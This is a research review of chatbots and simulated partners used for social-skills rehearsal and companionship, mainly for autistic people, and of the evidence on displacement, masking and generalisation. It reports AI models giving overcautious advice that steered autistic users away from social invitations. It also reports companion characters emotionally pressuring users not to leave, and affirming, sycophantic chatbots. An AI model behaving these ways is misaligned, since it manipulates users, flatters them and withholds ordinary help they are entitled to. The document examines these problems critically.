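Andresen and colleagues developed the training with autistic adults and say that it doesn't aim to make people conform to non-autistic standards. They will be able to check this with a questionnaire on camouflaging (masking) that participants complete before and after the training. If social difficulties fall without a rise in camouflaging, participants have probably found conversation easier. If camouflaging rises, some of the apparent improvement may come from participants working harder to hide their autism.

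## Companion chatbots as practice or as replacement

Researchers and training companies built the systems described so far to teach a skill or reduce a fear. Many more people talk to companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Paradot, whose characters act as friends or romantic partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 18 per cent used one to practise social interactions.

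An hour with a companion chatbot might prepare someone for a conversation with another person or take its place. Most studies of these apps measure how users feel, and only a few measure how much time users spend with other people.

### Users' own accounts

Elías López, a 34-year-old data analyst, learned at 30 that he was autistic. He works nights and rarely deals with colleagues. In Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, he describes the AI companion app Paradot as "like a training ground where I can feel safe". He talked to its characters about being autistic, which he found hard to discuss with people. He has since talked about it openly, and says people's reactions were very different from what he had feared.

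The app helped López find the words, but he learned that people would respond well only by telling them. A character that accepts everything couldn't have shown him that, just as a virtual shop assistant can't show what real staff think of a customer. His story is a strong case for companion apps as practice because he went on to have the conversation. But it is one man's account, and nobody observed his conversations before or after he started using the app.

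Other users want something that people don't give them. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), 14 of 15 Replika users named a gap in their human relationships that the app could fill. One was a 40-year-old woman with a disability that makes it hard to leave home, and her long withdrawal has left her anxious. She valued Replika's stability and its lack of expectations. Another user liked being able to change the subject abruptly without the app "taking it personally". That may be restful, but it is poor practice for talking to people, who are sometimes offended by abrupt changes of subject.

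People can use general chatbots in a similar way. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT by people who identified as autistic. Some were relieved that they didn't have to mask with it. Others asked it what confusing messages meant, or had it soften a blunt email. One person used it to work through difficult emotions and wrote that this "means that I don't overburden the people I love". That is displacement, since the user would otherwise have asked a person for help, but the user sees it as a kindness. The posts can't show how common any of this is, because people with strong opinions are more likely to post.

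### How a companion app differs from a training tool

A training tool has a goal, such as a sympathetic reply or a job offer from Molly Porter, while a companion app has no task beyond the relationship. There is therefore no skill to measure in a companion app, and no point at which the user has finished.

A companion chatbot also gives users a conversation partner but no feedback on their social skills. Someone who never asks the character a question may get the same warm replies as someone who does. In the Lend an Ear experiment, people who had a few short conversations without feedback hardly improved.

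Companion chatbots are also usually easy partners. López complains that Paradot's characters "say 'yes' to everything". Users can adjust a character's "emotional stability" themselves, whereas VR-JIT makes its interviewer sterner as the user improves.

Many people prefer an agreeable chatbot when they have a choice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of one language model. One version affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Afterwards, 55 per cent most wanted to keep talking to the affirming version. These participants tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the rest to say its advice was the most useful.

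Companies have a financial reason to give users what they prefer, because companion apps typically make money from continued use. Users of a good training tool, by contrast, should eventually stop needing it. De Freitas describes an audit of five large companion platforms, all of which put emotional pressure on users who tried to leave. One character said, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described grabbing the user's wrist. In a general sample of adults, such tactics kept people talking longer. A clingy chatbot could help users practise ending a conversation politely, but only if a coach then explained that leaving was fine. Noora's designers avoided the problem by refusing to make it a companion.

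### What each hypothesis predicts

According to the confidence hypothesis, talking to an agent makes conversation less daunting, and users then approach people with more confidence. If this is right, their contact with people should rise over the following weeks, especially if fear had been holding them back. They should also keep most of the gain if they later lose the app.

According to the displacement hypothesis, users meet a need through the agent that they would otherwise have met through other people. If so, their contact with people should fall as they use the agent more, and recover if the agent is taken away.

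Companion chatbots may serve as practice for some users and as a replacement for others, or do both for the same user at different times. Someone might talk to Paradot before a difficult conversation one month, then talk to it instead of having such a conversation the next. Studies commonly find that people feel better straight after a chat, but this is consistent with both hypotheses, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

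De Freitas reviews a six-week study of students that provides some evidence for the confidence hypothesis. Students who received a companion app designed to support well-being felt less lonely and more connected to their university than those who received nothing. But they may have felt more connected without talking to more people there, and most companion apps are not designed to support well-being.

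### Why surveys cannot decide

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than those who used it mainly for other purposes. Displacement of human contact could produce this difference, but so could unhappy people looking for company online, even if the app had no effect on them. Something else, such as a move to a new city, might cause both the unhappiness and the chatting.

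Surveys of current users can also miss people the app has helped. If the confidence hypothesis is right, some people will practise for a few months, make friends and delete the app.

Following the same people over time helps to show whether chatbot use or reduced contact with people came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with people in person (β = −0.17, meaning that one standard deviation more use went with 0.17 standard deviations less contact). Less contact went with lower well-being.

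However, the researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use that was meant to explain it. We therefore can't tell from the study whether heavy users had withdrawn from people or had always spent little time with them. More than 60 per cent of the original participants were also missing from the second survey. The link with intensity of use is inconsistent too. In the 2025 survey, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, after adjusting for whether they wanted companionship.

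Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, had better data on whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. When asked a single question about emotional isolation, people who had increased their social use of chatbots later reported feeling more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not reliably predict feeling less connected later.

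The two results suggest a loop in which loneliness leads people to chat with bots, which makes them lonelier. But the analyses were exploratory, and Folk told 404 Media that other changes in people's lives could be causing both the chatting and the loneliness. Repeated surveys can't rule that out. Losing a job in March, for example, might cause someone both to start chatting with a bot in April and to feel isolated by June.

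### Relief after a chat and contact with people

Random assignment removes this problem, because a job loss is equally likely in every group. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024; published in a journal in 2026), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues assigned some adults to talk to a friendly chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Others only rated their loneliness each day. Among the 314 people who completed the week with the chatbot, loneliness averaged 36.6 out of 100 before a session and 30.7 after it.

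The chatbot seems to have relieved people's loneliness for a while without making them less lonely from one day to the next. Over the week, loneliness fell by about 1.4 points a day in the group without a chatbot, compared with 0.9 in the chatbot group. The researchers did not measure participants' contact with other people, and left the effects on social anxiety and willingness to talk to others to future research.

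UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot worked no better than the journal. De Freitas points out that the paired students had briefly met face to face first, which may have helped. Even so, the human partners were ordinary students, while the researchers had designed the chatbot to be ideally supportive.

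In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without AI, so either change could have come from the time of year.

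People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than others who had started at the same level. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is not a randomised comparison, because participants chose how long to chat. Their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Someone having a bad month may well have chatted more and gone out less. The conditions the researchers did assign had very small effects. For example, people given personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those with a free choice (β = 0.03), after allowing for how long they chatted.

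Ibrahim's team tested the effect of constant approval in a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, who either discussed 12 personal dilemmas with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot or used no chatbot. Those with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one (d = 0.20). They spent about as much time with other people (d = −0.03).

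An affirming chatbot therefore made human company slightly less satisfying without reducing it, at least within three weeks. This seems to be because people compared that company with the chatbot. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but with the affirming chatbot the gap was only 0.13. People may eventually avoid company that satisfies them less, but the trial was too short to show whether they do.

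A further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is more worrying for anyone who rehearses with a companion. After a single conversation about a personal problem, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small, but someone who uses a chatbot to rehearse a difficult talk with their sister, and then feels that the matter is settled, may never talk to her about it.

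None of these trials recruited people for being autistic or socially anxious, so there is no randomised evidence on whether companion apps bring either group closer to people or keep them away. The closest indirect evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who found that participants who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it. If autistic adults trust chatbots very readily, as Noora's designers feared, some could be at greater risk of dependence, but no one has tested both steps together.

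### Forms of dependence

Dependence can mean attachment to the agent. In a study that De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. They also expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. These were active users, who are likely to be the most attached.

De Freitas suggests that guilt adds to this attachment. A character that acts hurt when the user leaves gives the user someone to look after, as well as a source of comfort. Time spent caring for the character may then replace time spent caring for people. Researchers have yet to test this proposal, but it would explain why a user might stay with an app that no longer makes them feel better.

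Someone can also depend on an agent without feeling anything for it. In one of the posts that Ma and colleagues collected, an autistic user said ChatGPT had been so helpful with communication that they could no longer send an email without it. They described it as if algorithms were talking to people through them, and said it "felt like the ultimate masking". Their messages were probably better received than before. To a researcher scoring only the emails, this would have looked like successful transfer, although the user had come to rely more on the software and less on their own judgement.

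In the month-long trial, average dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Among heavy users, dependence was more strongly linked to impersonal conversations than to open-ended ones. People may come to rely on an agent even if it doesn't act like a friend.

### Two weeks without AI

If AI use displaces contact with people, giving up AI should restore some of that contact. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

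The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | yes |
| Frequency of contact in person | +0.18 | yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | no |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | no, but the gap grew over time |
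| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | yes |

A drop of 0.10 is small. If scores are bell-shaped, it would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile of the comparison group. Dolan (2026) notes in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the researchers had planned the experiment to detect differences of at least 0.30. Mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change reliably.

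Participants' comments suggest how the extra contact came about. Of those who commented on changes in their social lives after the two-week break, about 19 per cent said they had sought more interaction. Nearly 8 per cent mentioned turning to people for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Another 9 per cent had more free time or fewer distractions, which might also happen to someone who gave up a different app. Forty-two per cent noticed little or no change.

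The experiment has weaknesses. Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, and they reported their own loneliness and contact. More of the two-week group completed the final survey (86 per cent compared with 74), probably because they could earn $80 for the break, while the others could earn less than $6. About a fifth of those in the two-week group who finished had broken the rules at least once, which may have made the effect look smaller. But it is the only one of these studies to show, with random assignment, that access to AI changes how much people see each other.

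The experiment has narrow implications for rehearsal agents. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84 per cent of participants, and only 3 per cent of the topics in their past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. So the experiment shows that AI can displace people even when users don't want it as a friend. A rehearsal agent that also answers everyday questions could do the same. An anxious person who asks it, rather than a flatmate, how to word a message to a colleague misses what may be one of the easiest real conversations available to them.

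The experiment didn't test practice of any kind, so it doesn't show that rehearsal itself reduces contact with people, or whether someone who had rehearsed would handle the next conversation better. It also didn't select people who found conversation difficult, and most of its participants had someone to turn to when the software was gone. Most people who practise sympathetic replies with Noora wouldn't otherwise have asked a friend to read out ten pieces of bad news. But rehearsal can replace human help in some cases, since nearly half of the IPS clients without the interview simulator practised with their employment specialist.

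### When there is little contact to displace

Defenders of companion apps can reply that some users have almost no human contact to lose and might spend the time alone if they had no chatbot. López works at night with hardly anyone to talk to, and the Replika user with a disability rarely leaves home.

If this is right, companion use should be linked to lower well-being mainly among people with plenty of friends, and much less among people with few. The 2025 survey of Character.AI users can be used to test this. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship. But the link between companionship and lower well-being was about the same whatever the size of a person's network, and a further test ruled out anything more than a small difference, so companions did not appear to make up for a lack of friends.

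Companion chatbots did not appear to do extra damage to isolated people, despite the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show that anything got worse.

Another result from the same survey supports the reply. Zhang and colleagues found that having a large social network was linked to a smaller advantage in well-being among intensive chatbot users than among other users. They take this as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But the same result also means that intensive use was more positively linked to well-being among people with small networks. The coefficient is 0.36 at one standard deviation below the average network size and 0.14 at one standard deviation above it. Chatbots may therefore help isolated people more, although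 happier isolated people may also have more energy for chatting.

The experimental evidence is thinner. In the three-week trial, the affirming chatbot narrowed the gap between people's willingness to seek advice from AI and from friends and family. The shift was no different in people with weaker social ties, even though they had less for the chatbot to displace.

The reply also covers only the contact a person has now. De Freitas and colleagues describe loneliness as a feeling that drives people to look for company, much as hunger drives them to look for food. If a chat every evening eases that feeling, someone with no friends may put less effort into finding one. The app would then displace a friendship that hasn't started yet, which no survey of current contacts can detect. But a person too frightened to approach anyone may not be looking for friends anyway, and for that person the relief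 might do no harm.

The alternative to a companion chatbot can be messaging another person rather than spending the evening alone. In the UBC trial, two weeks of messages from a stranger helped students who were new to their university, while a chatbot did not. Someone who can't leave home, or who, like López, can't bear the noise of a phone call, may still be able to text. But someone has to find the stranger, whereas a companion app is ready in a minute.

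## NeuroBridge and the dispute over who should adapt

Autistic people do the practising with Noora, the interview simulators and the robot Jibo. NeuroBridge, a web app from Tufts University in Massachusetts, is designed for non-autistic people to practise instead. In *NeuroBridge*, Haroon, Wigdor and colleagues (2025) describe how users chat with a simulated character who takes language literally, and learn to write messages that the character won't misread.

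### One message, three versions

The user enters a first name, pronouns and a topic they enjoy, and a language model invents a character who shares that interest. Someone who chooses machine learning, for example, meets Julia, a new friend, in a window that looks like a messaging app.

Suppose the user wants to ask Julia how to speed up a piece of image-recognition software. Before the message is sent, NeuroBridge offers three rewordings, and the user tries to pick the one that best suits an autistic reader. In one, the user asks what methods there are. In the other two, the user asks whether there is a way to do it or whether Julia knows how, which are yes-or-no questions if taken literally. If the user sends one of these, Julia asks whether they want to know if it's possible or want specific methods. A feedback panel then shows both readings, why the question about methods was clearer,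 and a follow-up message to send. If the user picks the clear version, Julia answers normally, and the panel shows how the other two could have been misunderstood.

Julia is the simulated conversation partner, and the panel provides coaching. The exercises cover four sources of misunderstanding: indirect requests, figures of speech, ambiguous emoji and bluntness. In the bluntness exercise, Julia writes something curt, and the user chooses from three replies, two of them offended and one that accepts the directness.

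Three autistic students advised the developers at three stages. For instance, they asked that the character say "Do you mean X or Y?" when a message is unclear, because they do this themselves. The developers did not mention autism in their instructions to the language model, to avoid drawing on its biases, and instead gave it examples of suitable messages.

### Tests with non-autistic users

Twelve non-autistic people aged 18 to 34, recruited on the Tufts campus, each used NeuroBridge in one ninety-minute session. They agreed that it had helped them recognise differences in communication style (5.8 out of 7 on average) and that it would influence how they communicated with autistic people (5.6). When a similar problem came up again, most picked the best wording and referred to the earlier feedback.

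That is level 1 of the transfer ladder, the practised task. The study had no comparison group and did not test participants beforehand, and none of them went on to talk to an autistic person. Haroon and colleagues call for research on how users behave with autistic friends and relatives.

Some users also came away with a lower opinion of autistic people. One judged the character's reading comprehension "a bit below average". Two others suspected that the software underestimated autistic people by treating a thumbs-up or a flame emoji as hard to interpret. The advisers had defended such examples, saying that simple things can be confusing in context. But every character has the same literal style, which many autistic people don't share, so a user who meets only Julia may learn a stereotype. In the bluntness exercise, several users didn't find the curt messages rude, and couldn't see why they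 were being offered replies such as "What's with the attitude?"

The study of a newer tool, NeuroWise, did include a comparison group. In *NeuroWise*, Tang, Mo and colleagues (2026) asked 30 non-autistic adults to exchange messages with Alex, a simulated autistic person. In the scenario, the user has just disrupted Alex's Friday pizza night by bringing home Thai food. Half of the participants saw a bar showing Alex's stress, explanations of what Alex might be experiencing, and suggested ways to respond. The other half chatted with Alex without these aids.

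Participants rated their agreement with two statements before and after a simulated conversation. One statement was that most communication problems would disappear if autistic people followed typical social rules. Agreement fell by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale among those who saw the explanations and rose by 0.30 among those who didn't, and the difference between the groups was reliable. Practising with an upset character and no explanation may therefore make people more inclined to blame autistic people. But the explanations also hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for, and the researchers measured attitudes immediately after just one conversation.

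### Is misunderstanding mutual?

The objection to training only autistic people is that misunderstanding comes from both sides, that training only one side teaches autistic people to mask, and that masking is harmful. The blog Autism Answers Back made a similar argument against Noora and proposed a version that would train both sides, let users choose among styles of reply, and use model answers written by autistic people.

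In *On the ontological status of autism*, Milton (2012) called the mutual misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people the double empathy problem. On this view, a conversation between them breaks down because they communicate and see the world differently, so neither person alone is at fault.

The best-known evidence comes from a version of the game Telephone, in which a researcher tells someone a story, that person retells it to the next, and so on down a chain. In the original experiment, with 72 people, chains of autistic people passed on as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while chains that alternated between the two lost details faster. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in which the mixed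 chains did no worse than the others.

The larger experiment is fairly strong evidence against a difference. Models that left out the type of chain predicted the data better, with Bayes factors of about 8 to 1 for a fictional story and 125 to 1 for a factual passage. Autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic ones, but that result was unpredicted and only just statistically significant.

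People also rated their rapport with their partners from 0 to 500. Those who retold the story in non-autistic chains gave ratings about 35 points higher than those in either mixed or autistic chains. Autistic people paired with one another reported hardly more rapport than mixed pairs did, which doesn't fit the idea that everyone gets on best with people like themselves. People who knew their partner's diagnosis gave slightly higher ratings, by about 20 points among listeners.

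Retelling a story is a narrow test, since the listener doesn't have to reply. Crompton and colleagues also suggest that some autistic participants may have been masking, which could have helped the mixed chains. If so, the mixed chains matched the others partly because those participants were making an extra effort, which the scores don't measure.

The theory itself is also in dispute. In *The double empathy problem* (2024), Livingston and colleagues argue that researchers have defined it poorly and confused it with other ideas, and they warn against applying it in practice until the research is stronger. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025) reply in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* that the older view, which locates the deficit in autistic people, has the same weakness. They cite a review that found 31 different definitions of empathy in autism research. They also argue that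 trouble between two autistic people doesn't refute the theory, because both have grown up under non-autistic norms. That may be true, but the theory is hard to test if smooth conversations between autistic people support it and difficult ones don't count against it.

However, the objection only requires that non-autistic people cause some of the trouble, even if mixed conversations go no worse than others. This weaker claim has better evidence. *Do you feel me?* cites a study in which non-autistic observers were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces than of non-autistic ones. Autistic observers found the autistic faces just as hard. Non-autistic people may also overlook their own part in a misunderstanding. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Double Empathy On Stage* (2026), a report of a keynote by Milton, describes research in which non-autistic relatives blamed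 the autistic person for misunderstandings, while the autistic person considered both sides.

### Does training teach masking?

Researchers often call masking "camouflaging". *Camouflaging in autism* gives examples such as imitating peers, preparing scripts for social situations and finding substitutes for eye contact.

Much of what people do with a rehearsal agent looks like masking, since an interview simulator is largely a way to prepare a script, but a script only counts as masking if its purpose is to pass as non-autistic. A person who learns to say "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" may be trying to hide that they are autistic, or to show a worried friend that they care. Researchers who count such sentences in a trial can't tell from the count which purpose the person had.

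The evidence that training increases masking is mostly indirect. *Camouflaging in an everyday social context*, an interview study, suggests that teaching non-autistic behaviour may give autistic people the message that they must conform to be accepted, but it didn't test any training. Its participants also said camouflaging helped them interpret non-autistic people and keep a conversation coordinated. To show that training increases masking, researchers would have to measure masking before and after the training, with a comparison group. None of the completed trials of rehearsal agents described so far did this, though the Danish STEPS researchers plan to.

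The kind of feedback users get probably matters here. Feedback can give them information about another person, as in "Your friend may not realise that you're worried about her", or tell them to change how they appear without giving a reason, as in "Look at me when you speak". The second kind seems more likely to encourage masking, but this is also untested.

### What masking costs

According to the review *Processes Associated with the Development of Depression in Autistic Individuals*, masking takes constant vigilance and often leaves people exhausted, stressed and feeling that nobody really knows them. It describes a study in which autistic adults who reported more masking also had more depression, general anxiety and social anxiety. *The association between autism, camouflaging and anxiety with suicidal ideation in women* found that anxiety partly explained a link between masking and suicidal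 thoughts.

These links don't establish how much harm masking does. Someone who is already anxious may mask more because they fear rejection, and bullying could cause both the masking and the depression. *The Relationship Between Camouflaging and Lifetime Depression* points out that earlier findings vary greatly and come from online surveys of people who said they were autistic, with depression measured only once. The accounts of exhaustion are harder to explain in these ways, because people are describing how the effort feels as they make it.

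Autistic people may mask for each other as well as for non-autistic people. In *Camouflaging in Autistic Adults is Modulated by Autistic and Neurotypical Characteristics*, autistic people said they would mask more with an autistic partner than with a non-autistic one, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The partners were imaginary, so people may behave differently with real ones. The researchers suggest that autistic people may mask more with those they most want to befriend. If so, more patient non-autistic partners would reduce the pressure to mask without removing it.

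### Three replies to the objection

Some autistic adults ask for this training. Nearly everyone Noora's developers asked wanted to get better at socialising, and most people in the Jibo team's survey wanted more balanced conversations. Refusing them a tool because it might encourage masking would overrule them about their own lives. Critics can answer that people may ask to change how they talk because they have been mocked for it. The people both teams asked also wanted something broader than sounding non-autistic. Someone who wants balanced conversations might welcome advice on telling whether a listener is interested or bored, but have no use for a lesson on eye contact.

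Jobs can depend on it too. An applicant usually meets the interviewer only once and can't have them train with NeuroBridge beforehand. Crompton and colleagues note that many autistic adults keep their diagnosis private to avoid discrimination, which also rules out asking the interviewer to adjust. For someone who needs work soon, practising with Molly Porter is a reasonable response to an unfair situation, but it doesn't make the situation fairer. Training interviewers could help every autistic applicant they later meet.

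The remaining reply is that learning a skill doesn't oblige anyone to use it. A person who knows how small talk works can use it with a landlord and drop it with friends. But other people can take that choice away, as when a manager pays for the course and then marks down an employee who still avoids small talk. *Camouflaging Autism in Pursuit of Friendship and Intimate Relationships*, a systematic review, concludes that the pressure to change already falls heavily on autistic people rather than on those around them.

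The replies justify offering training to adults who choose it and can stop. They are weaker for children, because parents and schools usually choose for them. They also don't justify non-autistic people leaving all the adapting to autistic people.

### Feeling capable and looking skilled

A study of autistic teenagers raises a different doubt about training visible skills. Hui-Jen Shyu, Yu-Wei Ryan Chen and Mei-Hui Tseng studied 117 autistic people aged 10 to 16 in mainstream classes in Taiwan and published the results in *Autism Research*. According to *Self-perception might matter more than observable social skills for autistic teens' well-being* (Petrova, 2026), teenagers who felt socially competent and had less social anxiety reported a better quality of life. Parents' ratings of the teenagers' practical social skills showed no reliable link with quality of life.

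The study can't establish that training should aim at confidence and leave skills alone. The researchers collected all the data at one time, so being happier may lead teenagers to judge themselves more capable, rather than the reverse. The teenagers also rated their own anxiety, competence and quality of life, and a gloomy week could have worsened all three ratings. Their parents rated their skills but had seen little of what happens at school.

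Social skill might also improve people's lives by making them feel capable. Suppose a girl learns how to join a lunch table, the others make room, and she starts to feel that she can make friends. The skill has made her life better, but a statistical model that compares teenagers who feel equally capable leaves out this benefit, so the skill appears to have no effect.

Proof that confidence improves teenagers' lives wouldn't show that an app can produce lasting confidence. In the CARE experiment, trainee counsellors who practised without feedback felt more capable while their empathy declined. A teenager whose confidence comes from a flattering chatbot may lose it at the first lunch with real people. A correlation also doesn't establish what training is for, because a teenager may want to learn to refuse a request whether or not that raises a quality-of-life score.

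The study is a good reason to measure anxiety and felt competence as well as skill. If a course improves a parent's ratings but leaves the teenager just as frightened, it has not helped with something the teenager cares about.

### What language models assume about autism

A tool that trains either side also contains assumptions about autism, which may come from the language model as much as from the developers. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) examined these assumptions in GPT-4o-mini, the model behind both SocialWise and NeuroWise. In each of 120 simulations, the model played four students with a group assignment due that afternoon. The researchers labelled one student autistic, kept the rest of that student's personality the same, and questioned the characters about the conversation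 afterwards.

Non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58 per cent of conversations with an autistic partner and 43 per cent of those with a non-autistic one. The questions about autism itself produced a more lopsided picture:

| What the characters reported | Autistic characters | Non-autistic characters |
|---|---|---|
| Treated the other differently because of the other's neurotype | 39% | 77% |
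| Had difficulties because of the other's neurotype | 76% | 35% |

The autistic characters nevertheless rated their treatment at 9.2 out of 10, and the model often described them as grateful for patience and support. Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrays autistic people as socially dependent on others. Asking whether someone's autism caused difficulties may have invited such answers, but a one-word label also changed the result in the first comparison, which used a neutral question. A non-autistic person who practises with a character like this may learn to be kind to autistic people without learning to treat them as equals.

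Models' assumptions also affect their advice. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, asked six models to choose between two courses of action, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. On average, the statement made the models about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, advised declining 16 per cent of the time without the statement and 74 per cent with it. Most of the models also became more likely to advise against going on a date.

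Some of the 11 autistic adults who looked at examples found the cautious advice supportive, while others found it infantilising. One said it "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics". The audit didn't establish which advice was better, and staying at home may be right for someone worn out by a day at work. But a coach that routinely recommends it would leave users with fewer chances to try out what they had practised. The audited models date from 2024 and 2025, so developers need to repeat such checks on the models they use now.

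Autistic workers and specialists had already disagreed about chatbot advice in a 2024 study by Jang and colleagues. According to a summary by Wohn and colleagues, autistic participants with questions about communication at work preferred a chatbot to a human adviser because it was convenient and its answers were structured and earnest, though some found that it jumped to wrong conclusions about them. Specialists thought the advice could be misleading or harmful and often assumed a non-autistic point of view. The workers were judging the experience of getting the advice, while the specialists were judging its possible effects. To find out who was right, researchers would have to ask both the workers who used the advice and the colleagues they used it with how it went.

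### Choosing an outcome measure

When researchers choose a trial's main outcome, they take a position on who should adapt. If they count eye contact, a user succeeds by behaving more like a non-autistic person. Yet the review *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that mutual gaze and small signals of listening, such as "mm-hm", are associated with better rapport in non-autistic pairs, while less of both is associated with better rapport in autistic pairs. These behaviours can therefore help or harm rapport, depending on the partner.

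Blinding raters stops them from favouring the trained group, but they can still favour a particular social style. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* (Jones, Botha and colleagues, 2023), 102 non-autistic students watched videos of people getting to know each other and tended to rate non-autistic people and their conversations most favourably. If raters like these score a trial, a participant can gain points by seeming less autistic, even if neither person in the conversation understands the other any better.

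How effective a programme appears can also depend on the measure used. *A randomized controlled trial to examine the effectiveness of the Dutch version* compared PEERS, a group programme in friendship skills, with another active course for 106 autistic adolescents. On the main measure, an observed conversation, both groups improved similarly in rapport and in starting and ending a conversation. On questionnaires, however, the adolescents in PEERS reported a larger gain in social skills than the others did, and their parents also reported more progress.

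A fairer test would ask both people in a conversation whether they felt understood, whether they understood the other person, and whether they would like to talk again. Researchers could check the second answer by asking each person what the other had meant. They could also ask how tiring the conversation was and how much each person had hidden, since a partner may be happier only because the user is working harder to please.

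Researchers could ask the same questions about NeuroBridge, with autistic partners judging whether its users had become easier to talk to. They could then compare four groups of pairs, training only the autistic person, only the non-autistic person, both or neither, to see which conversations improved and whether either person was worse off as a result.

Trials need to measure lasting outcomes with the same care. *Does Camouflaging Cause Reduced Quality of Life?* cites research in which adolescents said that masking left them without "true" friendships, but a trial that only counted friends would record those friendships as successes. Unless a trial asked employees about their experience, it would also count a job held for six months the same whether the employee was comfortable there or went home exhausted from masking.

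## How an agent should behave if skills are to carry over

In *An Implicit Technology of Generalization* (1977), the psychologists Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer reviewed how behavioural training programmes dealt with getting skills to carry over to other settings. The most common approach, which they called "train and hope", was to teach a skill and then see whether it turned up elsewhere. Many rehearsal agents still work this way. Stokes and Baer argued that trainers should plan for generalisation from the start, and agents can readily use several of the methods they collected.

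### Four old methods

The best-known way to help skills carry over is to train with enough varied examples. Someone who has practised returning a jumper to one virtual shop assistant may have learned only how to handle that assistant, so the agent should vary the character, the shop and the reason for the return while keeping the skill the same. The IMBUE trial suggested that variety may improve skill more than it reduces fear, so the agent should also let users practise the particular conversation they dread.

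Trainers can also build features of the real setting into the practice. If the real conversation will be spoken, the learner should practise aloud, with background noise and no chance to delete a sentence. Trainers can bring part of the training into the real setting too, by including someone from the learner's own life who will be there afterwards.

Natural rewards are the ones that ordinary life provides. For example, a colleague who is comforted may say more. A simulated partner should therefore open up after a good question and lose interest after a lecture. CARE's simulated patients did not react to empathy in this way.

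The remaining method is to fade the help. The agent gives prompts and praise less often and less predictably, until practice feels much like a situation where nobody comments. The robot Jibo, for example, reduced its reminders over time.

### A partner who is too easy

By default, language models are unusually pleasant to talk to. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested their system, Rehearsim, with 21 researchers who interview people for their studies. Each researcher entered interview questions, read simulated interviewees' answers and could ask follow-up questions. Afterwards, 17 of the 21 revised their questions or another part of their study plan.

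Nine of the 21 participants said the simulation made interviewing unrealistically easy. One hardly wanted to ask follow-up questions because the answers had already "covered everything", whereas real interviewees reveal things "bit by bit". Another, who studies deaf and hard-of-hearing people, found the simulated interviewees' language too advanced to give any practice in rephrasing questions. A vague question that would have puzzled a person still got a full answer, so the researcher had no sign that anything was wrong with the question.

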